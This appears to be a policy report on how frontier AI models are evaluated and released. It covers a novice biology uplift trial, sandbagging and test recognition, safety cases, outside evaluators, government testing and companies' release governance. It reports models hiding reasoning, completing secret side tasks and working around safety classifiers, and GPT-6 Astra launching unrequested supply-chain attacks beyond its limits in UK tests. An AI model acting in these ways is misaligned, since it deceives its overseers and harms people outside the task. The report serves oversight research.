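CB-1 concerns what people with basic training could do with a model's help, so the most direct test is to have such people attempt laboratory work with one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to have access to either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

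The participants worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, without instructions or teaching for the tasks. The core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers used a virus that is common in gene therapy. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

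4 of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The result does not show that the models were useless, because so few participants succeeded that the trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Some other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and more of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times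 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was not larger. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from video than from text.

The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in its last few weeks. Opus 5.5 came out 13 months after the trial ended. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people have had more practice using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

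The trial therefore cannot establish whether Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1. It is still good evidence that benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness to novices, because the models of mid-2025 already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. The gap between scores and usefulness may have narrowed since, but only another trial could show by how much. The trial also made some things easier for participants than they would be for an attacker, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately.

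### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may not behave as it would in real use. It might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cautiously than it would with a customer. Either would make it seem safer than it is. The Code requires testers to minimise this risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

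Developers can look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used an AI model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The company assumed only that a sandbagging model would probably reveal itself in its reasoning at least some of the time. The blogger thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this assumption would probably fail just when sandbagging became dangerous.

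Later evidence strengthens that objection. Of the models Anthropic had tested, Mythos 5.1 was among the best at controlling what appeared in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

Other checks do not depend on the model's reasoning being candid. Testers can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, and a jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. They can compare versions from different stages of training and look for suspicious, unexplained drops in ability. They can also study the model's internal activity, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sandbagging, but did find rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers. To hide a major ability, a model would have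 to defeat several of these checks at once, which is much harder than leaving a sentence out of its reasoning. But fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability, so a clean result makes sandbagging less likely without ruling it out.

### Benchmarks that saturate

A benchmark saturates when models score so highly that testers learn little from further improvement. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the expert average on the virology questions. Testers cannot determine from a score that high how far a model has passed the threshold.

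Saturation has already affected testing for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks. In a simulated covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for that risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are fair reasons to doubt the score, but they do not show that the model is below the tier. The cautious course is to assume that a model has an ability until a better test rules it out, as Anthropic does with CB-1.

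Developers can replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones or rely more on experts and human trials, but both take time. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 decision, pointed to Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive human tests and found that its newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change the result. Skipping them saves effort but makes it more important that the last full assessment was right.

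In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy in AI research were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes". The criticism is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress and whether the model could replace Anthropic's own researchers. These questions are closer to the real concern than any benchmark. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's impression of its own research the way they could check a benchmark result by rerunning the test.

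Test saturation matters less once Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the matching safeguards, because a higher score on the same test then changes little. CB-2 capabilities are harder to assess because the tests are newer and the judgement depends more on opinion.

### Criteria written by the developer

The Code lets each signatory set its own risk tiers and safety margin, so the developer would still decide what result is acceptable even if the tests were perfect.

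Anthropic changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, before it assessed Opus 5.5. It described the change as a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

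The new wording is more precise and therefore easier to test. It also seems harder for a model to meet. Experts said that Mythos 5.1 saved them meaningful time, a form of assistance that might have counted for more under the earlier wording. Anthropic may always have intended the stricter meaning, but readers comparing the Opus 5.5 finding with one from early 2026 still need to know that the definition has changed.

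Letting developers write the criteria is practical because they know their models best, the science is young, and a threshold fixed in law could be obsolete within a year. The Code also limits their freedom somewhat by requiring measurable tiers and a justification that the AI Office can read. But it gives the Office no common standard for judging that justification. Two signatories could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions while both following their frameworks.

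A regulator could narrow this gap without fixing every threshold in law. It could publish reference scenarios, such as a novice trying to produce a known pathogen, for the four listed risks and require each developer to explain how its tiers apply to each scenario. Developers could keep their own thresholds, but readers could compare them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. Nuclear operators and railways have long used safety cases. A developer who writes one has to explain why the test results justify a release, rather than leaving readers to work that out.

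Anthropic's evidence on Opus 5.5 and biological weapons could be arranged like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot replace a world-leading weapons specialist | Expert ratings, and weaknesses shared with Mythos 5.1 | Weaknesses that existed only in the test version, or that a new tool corrects |
| Classifiers stop novices from getting dangerous help | Attempts by testers to get past them | A reliable jailbreak |
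| Anthropic would discover and stop misuse quickly | Bug bounties, threat intelligence and rapid-response measures | Misuse spread thinly over many accounts |
| Attackers cannot obtain the weights | Security controls | Theft by an outsider or employee |

The last column is the main advantage because, if someone found a reliable jailbreak in November, Anthropic would know which part of the argument had failed and what to reassess. The Code already requires part of this, since signatories must justify accepting the risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's September proposal would apply similar documentation during training.

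Anthropic's August *Risk Report* considers whether a model might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that it has considered the right threats. It gives four arguments for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. These are based on earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training of the models in question and direct tests.

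Several arguments are more convincing than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose three checks each have a 20% chance of missing a hidden problem. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three rely on a false assumption that the model does not recognise tests, they could fail together, and the chance could be close to 20%. A safety case should therefore list shared assumptions as well as evidence.

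A developer that writes a safety case is still judging itself, because it chooses the claims and decides how much evidence is enough. People asked to argue that a model is safe may also stop looking for reasons why it isn't. The format makes the argument easier to challenge, since a critic can point to the specific claim that fails. But this helps only if the critic can see the evidence, and developers have good reasons to keep some evidence about biological weapons secret.

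## Outside evaluators, government testing and audits

A developer can show outsiders evidence that would be unsafe to publish. These outsiders do three separate jobs, which people loosely call "evaluation" or "audit". A tester examines the model. A risk reviewer reads the developer's own assessment and judges whether the evidence supports its conclusions. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its safety framework.

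If Heron-1's developer committed in its framework to four weeks of outside testing but allowed only two, a compliance auditor would report a breach even if the testers found nothing alarming and a risk reviewer found the developer's argument sound. A developer could also pass its audit with a dangerous model by fully following a weak framework.

| | Testing the model | Reviewing the risk assessment | Auditing compliance |
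|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards | The unredacted assessment, internal evidence and answers from staff | Internal records and staff interviews, sometimes technical systems |
| Who pays | A government, a nonprofit or the developer | A nonprofit or the developer | Usually the developer |
| Who sees the result | The developer; the public often gets a summary | The developer and usually the public, with redactions | Management and the board; outsiders may get a full report or nothing |
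| Can it delay a release? | Only if the developer or a regulator acts on it | Rarely, since reviews often come after release | Only if the developer has agreed to wait |

METR, the nonprofit that examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, also reviews risk assessments. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on evidence the public cannot see.

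This kind of review is good at finding bad arguments but less good at finding facts the developer has left out, because the reviewer works mainly from material the developer supplies. It is also slow. METR's publication list shows that its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report came out on 20 October and 5 November, too late to affect any release in August.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to compliance audits. It describes approaches ranging from "minimalist" to "comprehensive". In the minimalist version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but need not publish the result or delay anything because of it. In the comprehensive version, accountants and AI experts also interview staff and inspect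 technical systems. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. A company's promise to hire an independent auditor therefore means little until it says which approach it will use.

### External evaluation under the Code

Signatories to the Code of Practice that release a model with systemic risk must have independent external evaluators test it, in addition to testing it themselves. The European Commission defines an independent evaluator as a person or organisation that does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

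Signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, judged by the same standard that applies to their own testing teams. Where appropriate, this means access to the model's internal activity, its reasoning before it answers and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. Without that rule, a developer could train its next model to do well on the same questions.

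The Code's guideline of at least 20 business days for testing is demanding at the current pace of releases. Four weeks of testing on Opus 5.5 would have had to start by 25 August 2026, a week before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the model it later used as the main comparison.

A signatory can go ahead without outside testers in two cases. The first is when the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The second is when the signatory searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. A public call lasting 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. In the second case, the signatory must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

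The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it could reward a developer for offering bad terms. If a contract barred evaluators from publishing anything, the most credible ones might refuse it, and the developer could report that it had found nobody. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms the developer offered as well as evidence of the search.

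After release, signatories to the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to a version with few safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. The Code's appendix on testing before release sets no such limit, so an evaluator's right to publish before launch depends largely on its contract.

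The Code gives evaluators no veto. A signatory that receives an alarming result must take it into account, but still makes the decision itself.

### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the British government that tests frontier models, often before release. It has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter pointed out, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Developers sometimes cooperate extensively. According to OpenAI, AISI switched off the safety classifiers and let the agents use the live internet for a cyber evaluation of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

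The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary, and Congress has not made testing by CAISI a condition of release.

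A developer can in principle refuse a government test, limit it or launch before it is finished, but it may be unwise to annoy a government that has other ways to intervene. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that the US government had Claude Fable 5 switched off for a few weeks in June 2026 and kept GPT-5.6 under controlled release. Government testers therefore have more influence than their formal powers suggest, but outsiders have no published standard for predicting or challenging the outcome.

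### The UK institute's report on GPT-6 Astra

As an outside evaluator, AISI tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would stay within set limits on what it could attack. The test took place in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, against targets outside those limits, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The targets included simulated maintainers of open-source software, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains.

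OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Socket, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. That is about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks for Astra and 13 for Sol.

Both results can be true, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while a hacking exercise rewards finding another way in. AISI's figures count only completed attacks, so part of the difference may come from Astra's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to break the rules. Sol might have made other attempts that failed and so weren't counted.

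Even so, a customer who read only the system card would have had the wrong idea of how Astra might behave in a hacking task without its usual filters. The 29.2% figure is more relevant to people with fewer restrictions, such as trusted security firms and OpenAI's own staff. It does not predict what ordinary users will see, because the released service has those filters.

AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, but the public could not use them to judge the decision to launch.

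### State audits and auditor registries

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The Paypers calls these safety compliance audits, which suggests that auditors will mainly check whether a company has kept its own commitments. That would be a real improvement over relying on the company's word, but it would also give developers another reason to keep their frameworks short and vague.

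Annual audits are also not timed to model releases. Anthropic released at least four models between June and September 2026, and an auditor arriving in December could only have reviewed the release decisions after the fact. The audit would mainly affect a launch beforehand, if staff kept better records because they expected an auditor to read them.

As drafted in 2025, the California bill AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol in a new state registry and create a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. The 2025 version of SB 813, another California bill, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage.

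A registry would help a company or court identify an auditor and check for complaints. It would not show that the auditor understands frontier models unless auditors had to pass a competence test to enrol. The certification bill gives developers a stronger reason to take part, but it has a more serious weakness. If several bodies compete to certify models, developers may prefer the most lenient one, and an undeserved certificate could then make it harder for a victim to win a case. The state would have to supervise the certifiers closely and be willing to remove one.

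New York State has instead launched its own centre, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT, the state office that implements the RAISE Act, to review companies' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports. It could therefore test models and judge whether a framework is good, which the Illinois audits may not do. Its value will depend heavily on whether developers let it test models before release, though even then a bad result would not by itself stop a launch.

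### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, talk to the people who built it and notice problems that nobody thought to test for.

By early December, METR's team at Anthropic was the one clearly in place. It has six people, with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but these are for a more limited pilot.

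| Evaluator | Company | Work | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessment | In place, with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Under way, with limited access |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Agreement signed |
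| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Agreement signed |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, focused on the largest reinforcement learning run | Agreement signed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Agreement signed |

Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Excluding the architecture protects a valuable secret, but it could matter for safety if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

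These terms followed a dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is much closer to the original promise.

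In OpenAI's pilot, assessors can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each project needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people on a four-month project and will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but cannot remove a conclusion for being unfavourable. As of 16 November, nobody had announced the project's start date, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

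Critics focused on the limits of the assessors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

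Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right. An expert may learn more from source code and unfinished models than from a chat archive, and Apollo's project is well designed for its question. But someone who works on a fixed question and speaks only to approved colleagues sees less of the company than an employee does, and is unlikely to come across a problem outside that question.

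### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not be asked back, even if it is unpaid. METR does not accept payment for assessing risk, but developers give it free model access and usage credits. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably survive a dispute with one company, though it would find it hard to do its work without model access.

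Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic will pay it directly and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not strictly depend on Anthropic, but it has an obvious interest in staying on good terms with a partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

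Refusing all payment is only a partial solution, because few organisations can work for free. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the evaluators. Developers would still bear the cost but could not reward a friendly report with more work. Homewood and colleagues more modestly suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services.

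Employees face similar pressure. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may withhold information from reviewers if they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything or stand to gain from a successful launch. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An evaluator who depends on interviews should probably ask for private ones and publicly report any refusal, as METR has proposed.

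### Scarce expertise

Few organisations have all the skills needed for outside checks. In a May 2025 paper, Homewood and colleagues rate the four biggest accounting firms highly for compliance work and handling secrets but poorly for knowledge of frontier AI. Specialists such as METR and Apollo know the models well but had no record of compliance audits at the time. Pairing the two would cover both sets of skills, but it costs more and makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake.

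The people who study these questions are also a small group. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* and the Homewood paper share four authors, including Ziosi, so they are not fully independent support for outside review. One Carnegie author works at Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI, and another has since joined Anthropic. One of the Carnegie report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These links don't discredit the recommendations, but a rule excluding everyone with a link to a developer would leave very few qualified people.

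Outside checks can be useful even when they are small. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. Both companies had strong reasons to find these flaws first, so the results are better evidence for outside access than any general argument about trust.

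More evaluators would not remove the limits of the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. The difference between OpenAI's and AISI's results for Astra illustrates this. Independent testers help mainly by testing in settings that the developer did not choose.

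### Security and delay

Every outsider with access to an unreleased model or a company's defences is another possible route for a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive material to small groups. Tests can also cause harm directly. AISI disclosed that in one evaluation in July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs.

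These risks justify controlling evaluators' access but are a weak reason to refuse it. Companies already let outside auditors inspect their security, and evaluators can work on the developer's own hardware without taking a copy of the weights. The harder cases involve information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety, such as how a developer trained its model. If the developer withholds such information, a public note that it did so is a reasonable minimum, because readers can then give the evaluator's conclusions less weight.

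The most immediate drawback of outside testing for the developer is delay. Four weeks of testing can use up much of a company's lead over a competitor, and the final version of a model may exist for only a few days before launch. Evaluators can shorten the wait by preparing their tests on earlier versions and checking only the important differences at the end. This works less well when the developer changes the model substantially in the last weeks, which is also when a fresh test would be most useful.

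Homewood and colleagues consider three responses to a finding of non-compliance: the company can carry on, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. If the company carried on, the audit would record breaches without affecting what it did next. Requiring full compliance could stop a launch over a late changelog, which would be excessive, and staff would soon learn to hide small breaches from the auditor. Requiring compliance in key areas is the most sensible option, provided the developer names those areas in advance. Completed tests for the most dangerous capabilities and working protection for the model weights would be good areas to start with.

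## Who decides on a release, and on what evidence

The developer's own executives decide whether to release a model, though an outside evaluator can influence the decision. The executives rely on staff who run the tests and on internal reviewers who judge what the results mean. The less clear the results are, the more the decision depends on these people's judgement, and the more it matters who they are and who can overrule them. In explaining why it had placed Claude Opus 4.6 below one of its thresholds for AI research, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

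### The route through OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff submit the evidence in two reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The Capabilities Report gives the results of the automated tests that every covered model undergoes, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, how well they work and how much risk remains.

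After reading the Capabilities Report, SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as testing by outside experts. After reading the Safeguards Report, it can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose alternatives. Under the framework, SAG should keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, but it requires reviewers to justify the disruption they cause without a matching requirement that product teams justify their deadlines.

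At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises. OpenAI says leadership can decide without SAG's participation, so the group has no power to "filibuster". This stops SAG from blocking a release by never reaching a view, but it also allows leadership to skip the review.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is the only body in this chain that can overrule the chief executive. It can demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different course of action. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, so a reversal could come after customers have the model. That would be a serious weakness if OpenAI had released the model's weights, which nobody can recall, and a smaller one if the model ran only on OpenAI's own servers.

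Leadership appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. A member who often recommends delay could therefore lose the position without being dismissed.

OpenAI promises to record the reports that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI promises the public the test results and its reasons for the release, but not SAG's recommendation. Customers therefore might not learn that the chief executive had overruled SAG, even though employees could.

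### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* created the position of Responsible Scaling Officer to carry out the policy. Under the version in force until February 2026, staff sent a capability report to this officer and the chief executive, who together decided whether the model was below the relevant thresholds and whether to release it. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer had more formal power than SAG has, because the officer helped make the decision.

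Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside the company's management. The 2023 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The arrangement is meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. They were to elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust's main power over a release has been indirect, because it chooses directors who can replace the chief executive.

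In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust more direct powers over the evidence. The Trust can now request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, approve the company's choice of reviewer and expect regular briefings, so a trustee who doubts an assessment no longer has to rely on management alone. But an external review does not itself block a release, and outside reviews of Anthropic's last Risk Report took two months or more.

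One commenter on the same 2023 post doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The commenter believed that the board of a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public interest, could lawfully dismiss its chief executive even at great cost to shareholders, but was worried by a statement, apparently from Anthropic's general counsel, suggesting that it could not. Directors are unlikely to use a power they believe they lack. The Trust's newer powers partly address this objection because trustees can use them without dismissing anyone.

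Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 has corporate bodies, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, review and approve a response plan when a model's test results come close enough to a threshold to raise an alert. Version 3.0, from September 2025, allows general release only after the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Unlike OpenAI's framework, this makes approval a condition of release. But an outsider can't tell which executive is accountable for the result, or what happens if the councils disagree.

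### The Code's division of responsibility

The Code of Practice does not tell signatories who must approve a release. In the Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to defining four responsibilities for systemic risk and assigning them to suitable levels of the organisation. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be adequate:

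| Responsibility | Who holds it in the Code's model arrangement | Closest equivalent at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Safety and Security Committee; for the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland |
| Ownership: managing the risk | Executives who run the work that creates it, such as research | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run that work | SAG and the heads of safety functions |
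| Assurance: checking that the process is adequate | An internal auditor or similar party, sometimes with outsiders | Legal and compliance reviews; outside assessors |

Separating ownership from monitoring is the most demanding part. An executive whose team wants to release a model should not also check whether the team has managed the model's risks.

OpenAI may have moved away from that separation in July 2026. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left and that Saachi Jain had become his interim replacement. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, whose role has expanded to vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

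Chen has a point, since a reviewer who first sees a model a week before launch can do little except approve or delay it. But Glaese now holds responsibilities that the Code separates. OpenAI could still match the structure described in the Code if another executive, such as its chief compliance officer or head of preparedness, monitors systemic risk independently of research. It could also defend a different structure, because the one in the Code is only one way to fulfil the commitment.

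For the EU, OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models there. In principle, these directors could keep a model off the EU market even if the American parent released it elsewhere. But a parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so they are more likely to serve as a contact for regulators than to block a release the parent wants.

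Anthropic's board and Trust fit the oversight role well. Its Responsible Scaling Officer fits the monitoring role only if the officer does not also run research or product development. DeepMind's councils could fill several roles at once, which makes it harder to show that the people who manage a risk are not also checking their own work.

The commitment also covers culture. The Code's signs of a healthy culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and staff who can challenge decisions. A regulator can easily check an organisation chart, but will find it much harder to tell whether junior staff would contradict senior managers.

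### OpenAI's three stages

A safety review just before launch comes too late for a model that can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, environments that restrict what it can access. The company does not yet know how far it can trust the model's behaviour, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It now thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out, which tests whether the sandboxes can contain models that capable.

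In the second stage, internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. The review before this stage is very important because the model gains wider access. This access can include the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome. OpenAI can no longer depend on isolation, so it relies more on the model's own behaviour, restrictions built into the surrounding system and live monitoring for problems such as data theft.

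By the time OpenAI deploys a model externally, it should have evidence from its own employees' use as well as from tests. The evidence from employees is limited because they are unlikely to use the model the way criminals or confused customers would.

The three stages improve on a single decision at launch, but the post is vague about who conducts each review. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the board's committee. The *Preparedness Framework* is firmer and has SAG review the reports for every release it covers. The looser wording may just reflect the many small decisions in research, most of which do not need a senior committee. If OpenAI also applied it to external releases, the review requirement would be meaningfully weaker.

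OpenAI uses software to enforce one kind of approval. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that the company announced in November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. When a researcher starts the job, Control Room issues an identification number. The servers that run the model check this number each time the job requests output, and reject the request if somebody has ended the job. If Control Room fails, they reject all requests.

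Control Room stops a researcher in a hurry from ignoring a missing approval. But it doesn't improve the decisions it enforces, so a job with a poor safety case will run just as well as one with a good safety case if someone has approved both.

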